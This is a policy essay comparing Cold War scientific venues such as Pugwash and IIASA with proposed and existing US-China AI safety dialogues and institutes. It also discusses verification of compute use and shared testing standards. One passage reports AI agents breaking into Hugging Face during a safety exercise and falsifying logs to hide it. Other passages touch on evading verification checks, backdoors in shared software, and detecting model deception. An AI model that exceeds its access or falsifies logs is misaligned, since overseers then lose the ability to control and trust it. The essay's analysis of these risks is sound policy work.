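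IIASA needed political support in national capitals as well as good rules. After 1982 its American supporters worked from Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some people apparently thought of them as the "Cambridge mafia". In 1990 Robert White, the president of the National Academy of Engineering and a Washington figure already heavily involved in international climate research, agreed to take over their committee. McDonald lists his growing involvement among the factors that rebuilt confidence between the government and the committee.

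### Gaining influence

A venue's influence depended more on its access to leaders than on its charter. The sixth Dartmouth Conference, held in Kiev in 1971, discussed trade. Less than two hours after it ended, Soviet officials asked the Americans' four trade specialists to fly to Moscow at once. Premier Aleksei Kosygin talked to them for about four hours and asked them to tell President Nixon that he agreed with the conference's recommendations.

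Graham traces the trade proposals at the 1972 summit to that conference, but he was writing in the college's alumni magazine, and both governments may have wanted more trade anyway. Still, Kosygin did use the Americans to send a message, which is better evidence than there is for most unofficial talks.

Saunders was more cautious. He recalled visiting Yuli Vorontsov, a senior Soviet foreign ministry official, shortly before the Soviet Union announced its withdrawal from Afghanistan. Vorontsov questioned the group for about two hours, largely about the Afghan resistance and what might happen if Soviet troops left. US Secretary of State George Shultz arrived the next day to discuss the war. Saunders said he could not show that the visit had produced any particular idea.

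Saunders also claimed that virtually everyone who wrote the main articles and speeches of the "new political thinking", the change in Soviet foreign policy under Gorbachev, had taken part in the Dartmouth Conferences or a similar dialogue. This is hard to interpret because the Soviet authorities sent their leading foreign policy experts to such meetings, and those were the people most likely to write the articles in any case. Crediting the dialogues would require knowing how similar experts who never went abroad were thinking, and Saunders did not offer that comparison.

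Repeated contact between the same people may matter more than several of the features in the table. The Dartmouth regional conflicts group met about every six months for more than a decade, and the small Soviet-American group that grew out of Pugwash also lasted for years. Both gave participants time to move past prepared positions, and probably also to learn which of their counterparts had influence at home.

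First-rate scientists mattered where a venue's influence depended on science. Soviet physicists could hardly have accepted a technical argument about missile defence from people they did not respect, and European negotiators needed to trust the calculations in the acid rain model. CERN went furthest in concentrating scientists, as several of its members closed their national laboratories and sent the money and people to Geneva. The Dartmouth Conferences did not need such a concentration because they dealt with trade and regional wars, which called for other kinds of knowledge. IIASA's acid rain modellers also had influence without private access to leaders, because an official body wanted their results.

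### Was it détente all along?

A sceptic could say that the venues were a result of détente and that their design mattered little. Governments allowed contact when they wanted better relations and ended it when they did not. IIASA's history fits this view well, since the White House proposed the institute, abandoned it and came back to it as relations with Moscow changed. The best cases for the influence of Pugwash and the Dartmouth Conferences also date from the early 1970s, during détente.

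The conferences' full history fits this explanation less well, because it shows that venues could survive without détente. Pugwash began in 1957. The Dartmouth Conferences began in 1960, the year in which the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and a summit in Paris collapsed. In 1981, after détente had ended, Dartmouth participants created the groups on arms control and regional conflicts to find out what had gone wrong with it. A Russian colleague of Saunders, writing for RIAC, a Russian foreign policy council, remembered that they met in "very difficult years". IIASA survived seven years without White House support.

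Venues may still have needed willing leaders in order to change policy, since a leader who does not want an agreement will not make one, however good the messenger. But unofficial talks can also do more when official relations are bad. The Moscow Times (2025) quotes a source who thought that unofficial American–Russian meetings about Ukraine might have "lost their relevance" once the governments opened their own channels. If that is right, good relations help unofficial talks produce agreements but make them less necessary for communication.

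Support from leaders was not enough by itself either. Johnson wanted an East–West institute in June 1966 and Kosygin was receptive to the idea by 1967, but negotiators did not settle its design until 1972. IIASA probably needed both willing leaders and a design they could agree to.

The second half of the sceptic's case, that people study the venues that lasted, is harder to answer. Stewart says citizens' efforts of this sort are likely to fail more often than succeed. Suppose there were 40 East–West schemes, 30 of them nongovernmental, and one in ten of each type lasted. Historians would find three nongovernmental survivors and one governmental one. They might conclude that being nongovernmental helped schemes last, although in this example it made no difference.

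Privacy makes the problem worse because it hides failures. Pipes wrote his account at the time but did not dare publish it, because the meetings were strictly confidential. It came out 36 years later. Other bad meetings presumably left no account. Even the successes can look smoother in hindsight than they were. Stewart's book presents the Dartmouth Conferences as the longest continuous dialogue between citizens of the two countries, but their revival in 2014 implies that they had lapsed or nearly lapsed.

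The best partial remedy is to look at cases where one feature of a venue changed and most of the others stayed the same. After Pugwash lost Cyrus Eaton's money and staff, its next conference was less well organised, but it became easier for Americans to defend. IIASA lost its American government funding and survived because a private academy could take over the American seat. These cases are better evidence than a list of what successful venues had in common, because each venue can be compared with itself before the change. However, they show only how existing venues cope with change, not which proposals become venues.

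There are ten features and only a handful of venues, so nobody can work out how much each feature contributed. No standing institute had all ten features while the leaders of both rival countries wanted it closed. IIASA came closest in 1982, before Moscow reversed its decision to leave.

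## What neutral AI institutes and meetings have been proposed or set up?

AI has meetings that resemble Pugwash but no institute like IIASA. Since at least 2019, people have proposed research institutes that rivals could share, but none with American and Chinese members and a resident staff seems to have opened. Several bodies that sound international are for allies. Others are neutral between governments and companies, but not necessarily between the United States and China.

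### Meetings of scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest AI equivalent of the Pugwash conferences. A nonprofit called the Safe AI Forum organises them for senior AI researchers from China and the West. Participants have included Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. The group first met in England in 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025.

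*AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's account of the Venice meeting, opens with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and explicitly compares the meeting with Pugwash. Gardels edits a magazine belonging to the Berggruen Institute, which owns the Venice venue, and he gives both groups generous credit. He says Pugwash helped to bring about several treaties, including the ABM Treaty, though the evidence for its role in that one is much more mixed. He also calls the Venice statement the first consensus between leading scientists of East and West on common ground for regulating AI. But the same group had already agreed in Beijing on things that AI systems must never do, such as copying themselves without permission or deceiving their creators, and the Venice statement builds on that list.

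The Venice participants made three recommendations:

- Governments should create an international body to bring their AI safety authorities together. It would see that every country had a minimum set of precautions, including a register of models and warning levels that trigger action.
- Developers of frontier models should have to show their own governments that a system will not cross the lines agreed in Beijing. A weak model would need only light testing. Once a model came close to a line, its developer would have to submit a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the chance of harm is low, as engineers in other dangerous industries already do.
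- Governments, companies and philanthropists should pay for independent research on safety and on verification, meaning ways for one country to check another's claims about its AI systems. The money should eventually equal a third of what the world spends on AI research and development.

This is far more detailed than the Vienna Declaration of 1958, and the third recommendation is for an enormous sum. But Pugwash's history suggests that the text of a statement matters less than who hears the argument in private afterwards. Soviet physicists who changed their minds about missile defence could take the matter to people who worked for Brezhnev. Today companies hold the frontier models, while many of the best-known scientists at these dialogues work in universities. Gardels thinks their distance from profit gives them moral weight, but it also means that convincing every scientist at a dialogue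 would not convince the people who decide what to build.

Singapore has tried something similar with a wider group. In April 2025 its government invited researchers from universities, companies and public institutes, including Americans and Chinese, to a meeting alongside a large machine learning conference. They produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research problems in assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones and controlling them once they are in use. Singapore did not create a joint laboratory to work on these problems, so others would have to do the research.

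Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought experts together to discuss AI in national security. According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, this unofficial (Track II) dialogue helped lay the groundwork for a meeting between the two governments in Geneva in May 2024. It may have helped, but as with Pugwash, governments that allow such talks may already be considering official ones.

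Brookings also published a report in 2026 on how the two sides understand the risks of AI in the hands of nonstate actors, such as terrorists and criminals. That May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a main aim of the official talks was to keep powerful models away from such people. The report may have influenced that aim, though officials could easily have thought of the danger themselves.

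### Talks between the American and Chinese governments

Little followed the Geneva meeting. Later in 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but cooperation then stalled, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. It resumed in 2026:

| 2026 | Where | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| May | Beijing, Trump and Xi | an agreement to start a government dialogue on AI |
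| September | United States, trade negotiators | the first session of that dialogue |
| late September | Washington, Trump and Xi | a plan for a channel to report AI incidents, and for another round of talks in November |
| 19 November | Shenzhen, Trump and Xi | by Bessent's account, an understanding that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI |

The American and Chinese governments do not use the same name for AI. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. IIASA's founders spent months on the phrase "modern societies", so the disagreement need not be serious, and it is probably sensible to let each side use its own term.

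In a speech in November, Bessent said that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about a serious AI incident. He also expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Exchanging test methods is the closest thing to shared safety research that the two governments have mentioned. But the exchange would be between officials, and nobody has announced a place or a staff for it.

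The incident channel is also still mostly a plan. A week after the speech, public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other, and give the job to people with technical training, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes.

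He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. This happened in 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Neither government could promptly warn of such an incident unless the company noticed it and told someone.

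One weakness of the US–China AI dialogue is that it is part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the first session as part of the economic and trade consultations. Before the session, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua had suggested handling disputes such as chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. IIASA's founders did roughly the same when they left out strategic subjects. But the officials who discuss tariffs also handle the AI talks.

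On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. China threatened countermeasures, but its account of the meeting still promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The talks have therefore survived one quarrel over chips, but they may not survive the end of the trade truce, due in January 2027. The White House cited martial law in Poland when it withdrew support from IIASA, even though martial law had nothing to do with the institute.

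The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is loosely defined. On television, Bessent described it once as covering any military decision and once as covering major operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

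By early December neither government seemed to have announced that the November round had taken place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. China has said it will keep talking to Washington but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

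### The Swiss proposal

In June 2019, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger of ETH Zurich proposed a politically neutral hub for basic AI research, in an article that Diplomatic Courier republished. They worried that a few companies were gathering most of the talent and computing power, and that research was becoming less open because governments had begun to treat AI as a strategic resource. Countries without leading companies could come to depend on decisions made in Washington, Beijing or Silicon Valley.

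The hub would be a workplace good enough to attract the best researchers in the world. It would study the technical and social risks of AI and ways to manage them, help develop norms and good practice, and train researchers. Scientists from different disciplines could also use it to work on particular global problems. Fischer and Wenger wanted Switzerland to host it, citing the country's neutrality, its technical universities and its experience of bringing governments and private organisations together.

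Their article does not mention IIASA, which did much the same jobs. Nor does it explain who the members would be, how they would vote, who would pay or who would choose the staff, which took IIASA's founders almost six years to settle. A short public argument could hardly cover these questions, but they are the ones on which the United States and China would be most likely to disagree.

A well-funded public institute could have worked fairly near the frontier in 2019, but to do so now it would need far more compute or a company's cooperation. Basic research also includes work that makes AI systems more capable, which a rival government would be less willing to share than safety research.

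Nobody has built the hub, but Switzerland has smaller projects described in some of the same terms. In July 2022 a laboratory called Lab42 opened in a villa in Davos. Donors including Swiss cantons, the town and the bank UBS paid for it, and it employed a dozen researchers in early 2023, according to Swissinfo's *A 'neutral' hub for artificial intelligence in the Swiss Alps*. It ran online contests built on puzzles that AI systems of the time could not solve, and invited the winners to Davos. About 100 scientists and partners visited in the first months.

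Lab42 aimed to understand human intelligence and build AI that matched it. It was not a safety institute, or really a meeting place for rivals. The mayor of Davos wanted a third centre of AI research that belonged to neither a corporation nor a state, and the laboratory's founder, Pascal Kaufmann, hoped it would help Europe compete with the United States and China. For them, "neutral" meant independent of both countries, which gives an American and a Chinese scientist no particular reason to go there together. Fischer told Swissinfo that she still thought Switzerland was a credible host but that cooperation had become harder, and pointed to American export controls on chips.

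The Swiss government has also backed the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which began at Davos in January 2024. ICAIN helps researchers in poorer countries get computing power and expertise. It is closer in purpose to the physics centre at Trieste than to IIASA.

### Plans for a "CERN for AI"

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers very different proposals. The researcher Kevin Kohler counted fourteen such proposals in 2025 and sorted them into four groups, ranging from shared computing centres to international safety-testing facilities (Wallsten, 2026, *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*). Some supporters mainly want Europe to have its own leading models. Others want many countries to do safety research together, and only that version could plausibly work as a neutral venue.

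In 2023 Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues gave the safety version its own name, the "AI Safety Project". Its researchers would have more compute, more engineers and better access to advanced models than a university could offer. Ho and his colleagues mainly worried that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that have frontier models, and that those companies might refuse to share their models for commercial or security reasons.

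A Chatham House essay makes much the same case and raises the same doubts. It describes an institute with its own data centres and arrangements for examining companies' models and training data. Such an institute could produce things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as common reliability tests and tools for auditors. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, has argued that an international institution could do this research in a controlled setting without a profit motive. The essay also suggests that a technology company would find it harder to capture an institute of many states than a small national one.

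A neutral institute has considerable drawbacks. If it does not build the most capable systems, it depends on what their developers choose to tell it, and its staff will usually learn of a problem after the developer does. Good researchers may prefer to work where the newest models are. Some tests require a copy of the model, and each copy increases the risk of theft.

Sharing models for testing is difficult even without foreign governments. Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). An institute with Chinese staff would presumably find it even harder to get an unreleased model.

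Wallsten objects instead that expensive shared equipment invites fights over where to put it, who pays and who controls it. A bigger budget probably does make these fights worse. But IIASA's members argued for years about its site even though it needed little more than offices, a library and a computer, so staying small does not avoid the problem if governments take part.

### Plans for allies

Some proposed institutes sound similar to IIASA but would exclude the rival power. In 2022 Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI argued for a Multilateral AI Research Institute, which a US government commission on AI and national security had recommended the year before. The institute would pool research money and talent among the United States and like-minded countries. It was partly meant to strengthen those countries against China, and admitting Chinese members would have defeated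 that purpose.

The most detailed "CERN for AI" plan that Wallsten found, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, has a budget of €35 billion and 3,000 staff. It is meant for European countries and trusted partners. Such plans resemble CERN more closely than the neutral proposals do, since CERN's founders were also friendly states. An institute of allies could produce good safety research and would face fewer problems with export controls. But it would have as much trouble as a national laboratory convincing Beijing of an awkward result.

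Several writers take the opposite approach and want to include everyone, through an international agency to regulate superintelligence or an international monopoly on advanced AI research. The model is the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, which the Soviet Union did not accept. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that such proposals face some of the same obstacles that defeated international control of atomic energy. They suggest that joint research on safety might succeed even if the larger schemes fail, because whoever first builds a very powerful system would then be more likely to know how to control it. As a modest first step, they propose bringing Chinese experts into the existing international forums on AI safety.

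That order seems better than starting with a monopoly. A government can let a few scientists attend a meeting and change its mind the next year, but to join an international programme it would have to give up its own, or at least those of its companies.

### A small institute far from the capitals

Scott Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, wants an institute that does no work on AI models. He thinks governments are arguing about how to govern AI before anyone has worked out what the problem is. He notes that the phrase "AI safety" alone has at least four meanings, from making a system pursue its intended goals to designing institutions to oversee the companies.

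Wallsten models his proposal on the RAND Corporation, the American research organisation where analysts worked out much of the theory of nuclear deterrence in the 1950s. He argues that researchers can study competition between AI developers without access to the AI models, just as RAND's analysts did not need uranium. He proposes about fourteen resident scholars from fields such as economics, computer science and international relations, with a budget of about $12 million a year. They would assess each year whether companies' safety policies actually restrain them, build formal models of AI competition, prepare scenarios for regulators and investigate failures.

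Wallsten wants an institute outside any government or university, far from political capitals, with an endowment that its donors cannot take back. Much of this design responds to problems at other institutions. The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute and gave it a new mission within two years of creating it. In 2024, Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute, an influential research group on AI risk, although the institute still had donors.

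Providing $12 million a year would require an endowment of $240 million to $300 million, at the 4 or 5 per cent that endowments commonly spend annually. That is a lot to raise at once, but Meta put $280 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its content decisions. An endowment would also have protected IIASA better than its distance from Washington did when the White House stopped sending money in 1982.

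However, the institute would be neutral in a narrower sense than IIASA. It would be independent of governments, companies and donors, but Wallsten leaves open whether it should start from one country's point of view. Wallsten notes that RAND worked for one side of the Cold War and still produced ideas that both sides could use.

The history of the ABM Treaty partly supports him, since the argument against missile defence also began with specialists on one side, though persuading Soviet scientists took years of private meetings. An institute like this could supply the ideas, but discussing them with the Chinese would still require a forum like Pugwash or IIASA.

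His claim that the institute would not need access to the companies' systems is convincing for the formal models but less so for investigating failures. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, outsiders would have needed records from the companies involved to find out what had happened.

Wallsten suggests that the founders of his proposed institute should redesign or close it if its research has not informed any policy or company decision within five years. That test would have been hard for IIASA to pass, because its acid rain model did not reach negotiators until 14 years after the institute was founded. Wallsten also admits that RAND's analysts assumed too much rationality, with terrible results in Vietnam.

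### Bodies that already exist

The United Nations established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It follows the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published research and does not do its own. The forty members serve in a personal capacity, much as Pugwash participants did. Wallsten thinks the panel and his institute would complement each other, because the panel needs others to produce the evidence it summarises. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition had more than 100 expert contributors and the backing of more than 30 countries and international organisations, also relies on research done elsewhere. Both could give an institute's findings a wide audience, but neither provides laboratories or steady work alongside colleagues from a rival country.

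National AI safety institutes carry out tests. Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes in 2023, and in 2024 ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, formed an international network. China was not a founding member. The network lets governments compare methods, and some of its members have examined frontier models with the companies' permission, which gives it a practical advantage over institutes that have only been proposed.

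The network's weakness is that each institute answers to its own government. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Wallsten treats the two changes as similar setbacks. The American one looks more serious, because the commerce secretary publicly linked the old mission with censorship, while the British institute still tests frontier models. IIASA's members could withdraw their funding, but no single member could change the institute's purpose.

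In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026, according to Pogled.info's *Китайският подход задава посоката за глобалното управление на изкуствения интелект* ("The Chinese approach sets the direction for the global governance of artificial intelligence"), a Bulgarian article that is very favourable to China. The article describes the organisation as the first intergovernmental body devoted to AI, with the job of coordinating countries' needs, rules and standards. It is unclear which countries have signed the agreement and how many have ratified it.

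The organisation grew out of an annual conference in Shanghai. Xi opened the 2026 meeting, and the UN secretary-general attended, as did representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) emphasises open-source software, which anyone may use and change, and helping poorer countries develop their own AI. Many governments would find that more useful than research on controlling frontier models. But China proposed the organisation and is to host it, so it isn't neutral ground for the United States. President Trump has also said that he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

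In April 2026, sixteen Chinese scientific societies in fields such as automation and computer science also started an initiative on AI governance that called for keeping politics out of science, according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*. The societies belong to the China Association for Science and Technology, which is nominally nongovernmental, much as the Soviet Academy of Sciences was. They had reason to complain. Weeks earlier, by CoinGeek's account, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, had refused papers from certain Chinese scholars because of American sanctions and barred them from reviewing. Several Chinese organisations then shunned the conference.

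## What AI safety research could rival countries do together?

The quarrel over NeurIPS was about who could take part in a conference, but a shared institute would also have to decide what its staff could work on. IIASA did no confidential research, and an AI safety institute could easily adopt the same rule. It is less clear how much useful work would remain, because companies and governments keep secret many of the details that matter for safety.

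Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, tried to sort the work that rivals could share from the work they could not. Their definition of "cooperation" includes countries pursuing the same goal separately as well as working together. An institute like IIASA would do joint work, so some of the research they consider safe would not need an institute.

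### Four ways cooperation could backfire

Bucknall and colleagues list four risks:

- Safety research may make AI systems more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, improves a model's performance as well as its safety. A country that wants such gains for itself will not want to share them.
- A rival may gain more than its partner does, either from the results or from the knowledge and equipment it receives in order to take part.
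- The work may expose secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks need to know where those networks are weak.
- A partner may do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software or using shared computers for another purpose.

Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory that Microsoft set up in China in 1998, illustrates the first two. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI research everywhere. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company. Microsoft presumably thought this commercial research was worthwhile. But an institute on the IIASA model would also train people who then went home, and its founders would have to count that as a benefit.

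Universities and governments already have ways to manage such risks. Researchers check partners against sanctions lists and look for military links, and companies report some foreign investments to the government. Bucknall and colleagues think that few of these checks consider what a particular kind of AI research might give away. They therefore rated four areas against each risk:

| Area | Makes AI more capable generally | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
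|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

People seldom learn to build better systems from verification, because it checks facts the owner already knows, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The two sides can also agree in advance on what a check may reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft observe their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors could still learn about a data centre's chips or security. A partner could also build a flaw into the method so that it can later pretend to comply. Developing the method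 in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would make this harder.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as how to report an AI incident or what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Writing them mostly means recording what both sides already know, and nobody needs access to a model. The problem is political, because governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues give a Chinese example from telecommunications but regard such abuse as the exception.

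Infrastructure, meaning the computers and software that researchers use, gets the worst ratings because chips that run safety experiments can also train a dangerous system. Sharing the machines does give each partner a better chance of noticing what the others run on them. Some software is fairly harmless to share, such as the British institute's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Project Moonshot*, which help people test models and probably reveal nothing sensitive.

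Evaluations test what a system can do and how it behaves. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to get the best possible performance out of it, and their techniques can help anyone who wants a more capable model. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their systems. Testing whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons also requires people who know about such weapons.

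Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas to cooperate on, but they don't say that rivals should avoid the other two. The ratings are the group's judgements of risk and don't weigh it against benefits. Several of the low ratings assume that the partners will leave out the sensitive parts. That is a reasonable plan, but those parts may be the ones worth doing.

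The ratings may also reflect who made them. Every author works at an institution in North America or Europe, and two work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues whose participants called for verification research when they met in Venice. Chinese researchers might have rated the risk from foreign inspectors in data centres higher.

### How much American and Chinese researchers already publish together

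American and Chinese researchers co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in a decade, more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent partner and has remained so since, though their chart omits 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

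WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* reports that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, or 2.7 per cent, had authors from both American and Chinese institutions. The year before, it was 134 of 4,497, or 3.0 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

Over a longer period the trend looks worse. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that American–Chinese collaboration in AI peaked in 2019. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told the magazine that he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, and that people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. His impression is compatible with WIRED's count, since a researcher could easily know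 nobody who had worked on that 3 per cent of papers.

The 2026 quarrel over NeurIPS was also partly a mistake. The organisers reversed their ban on sanctioned institutions after four days and apologised, saying they had meant to apply only a list of drug traffickers and terrorist groups. The China Association for Science and Technology still said it would not count papers accepted that year when assessing scientists' work. Some Chinese researchers decided not to submit papers for fear of harming their careers.

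Figures on joint papers may be slow to show such effects. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) points out that co-authorship reflects government action only indirectly and after a publication lag. If new joint projects stopped in 2026, papers already under way would keep coming out for some time.

China has enough safety researchers to be a serious partner. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* counts 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation, and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation. Yearly Chinese output grew by 365 per cent over the period, while American output grew by 66 per cent. The counts are estimates, because the Observatory, a Georgetown University project, used a broad definition of safety and trained a model to pick out the articles. An earlier edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, put safety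 at about 2 per cent of all AI research.

These papers already meet IIASA's rule, since their authors published them. But the authors wrote them without a neutral institute, and probably few of the authors needed a company's unreleased model. An institute would have to do something that co-authors working in different places cannot.

### Checking that a rival keeps an agreement

Suppose the United States and China agreed that no company would widely release a frontier model until it had passed certain safety tests. Each government would want to know that the other's companies had tested the same model they released and had not trained another one in secret.

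*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, describes six largely independent ways to check whether countries are complying with such agreements. Chips could keep secure records of what they run. Devices on the connections between chips could intercept the data passing through. Sensors could measure a data centre's power use for comparison with the work the company claims to have done. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and each country's own intelligence agencies.

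The sensor method works like an audit. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and runs for 100 days, giving it 1,000,000 chip-days. The company says that it used 600,000 to train a model and 250,000 to serve customers. If power readings suggest that the chips were busy 95 per cent of the time, they did 950,000 chip-days of work, and 100,000 are unexplained, equivalent to 1,000 chips running the whole time. But if the estimate from the power readings could be wrong by a tenth either way, nearly all of the gap could be measurement error. Inspectors would also have to rerun samples of the declared work on a computer that both sides trusted, to check that the company had described it honestly.

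The method could leak a great deal if it were badly designed, because intercepted traffic between chips may contain parts of the model, its data and its code. The inspecting side should therefore receive only a yes or no from a machine that both sides have examined. People who design such devices may also need detailed knowledge of the chips, although some proposed designs work without it. The research would add little to what AI systems can do, since it concerns measuring and proving things about computers. Developing the method would take chips, test equipment and a small cluster of computers that both sides could physically guard, but probably not a company's latest model.

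Verification research could mostly follow IIASA's rule, because an institute could publish the designs and let anyone look for flaws. The inspections would be confidential, and governments would have to run them separately. Whistleblower schemes and spying would also be unsuitable for a shared institute.

Baker and colleagues think a cheating country could probably evade the methods that rely on chips and devices until those methods improve substantially. They list unsolved problems, including how to recognise data fabricated to fool a check and how to predict the power use of a given computing task. A joint institute has a clear advantage in this research because neither government is likely to trust a device that the other has built alone. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on a similar problem during the Cold War, when their Joint Verification Experiment tried out ways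 to monitor nuclear tests.

### Agreeing on how to test

Two laboratories can test the same model and report very different results. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing each of a set of hacking tasks on any one attempt, a laboratory that allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 20 per cent. A laboratory that allows five independent attempts and counts any success will report about 67 per cent, because the chance of failing all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. A government that read both reports might mistakenly think they described different models.

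A shared testing standard could specify how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and how testers check whether its training data included the questions. Such a standard falls between two of the areas in Bucknall and colleagues' table. Rules for reporting results are a protocol, which they consider safe, but the tests themselves are evaluations, which they consider riskier. A government could agree to the rules while keeping its test questions about viruses or power grids secret.

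A more detailed standard could reveal more sensitive information. A rule on how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities would have to describe their methods, which can also make models perform better. A good test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model gives false or biased answers. They also point out that tests in many languages need expertise from many countries.

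Most of this work needs only the access that a paying customer has. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, who proposed the AI Safety Project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, say that researchers can develop tests effectively by sending questions to a model and reading its answers, without a copy of it. A neutral institute could therefore work on testing standards much more easily than on research that needs a model's internals. But shared standards would not ensure that Beijing believed an American laboratory's result, since the laboratory could follow the agreed procedure on the wrong model or misreport the score. Verification research might eventually help, because it includes ways to prove that a reported result is accurate.

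A common definition of an AI incident would also be useful, since the American and Chinese governments have not published one for their planned channel. Negotiators could write one without an institute, but researchers from both countries could first test it on past incidents to see where they disagree.

### Reading a model's internals

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internals, not just its answers, to work out what it is computing. They might look for a pattern of activity that appears when a model states something false, then check whether it also appears when the model seems to be telling the truth. If this worked reliably, it could reveal problems that can't be seen in the model's answers.

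Bucknall and colleagues did not rate interpretability, but their four risks can be applied to it. The chance of a leak depends almost entirely on which model researchers study. To examine a company's private model, they need its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. If the developer has already published the weights, only the researchers' own findings could leak.

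Research into how models work could also make them more capable, since understanding why a model makes mistakes may help someone correct them or design a better model. It therefore seems riskier than verification in this respect, though nobody can say in advance by how much. An institute that published everything would at least give both countries the gains, but a government that thought it was ahead might still regard that as a loss.

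Ho and colleagues say that interpretability research needs access to a model's weights and design but may not need the newest model. This suits a neutral institute, provided that findings about older models still hold for new ones. A method that detects deception in one model could fail on a more capable one that represents the same things differently. Researchers at the institute could publish a promising method, but AI companies would have to check whether it worked on their own systems.

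### Models that belong to companies

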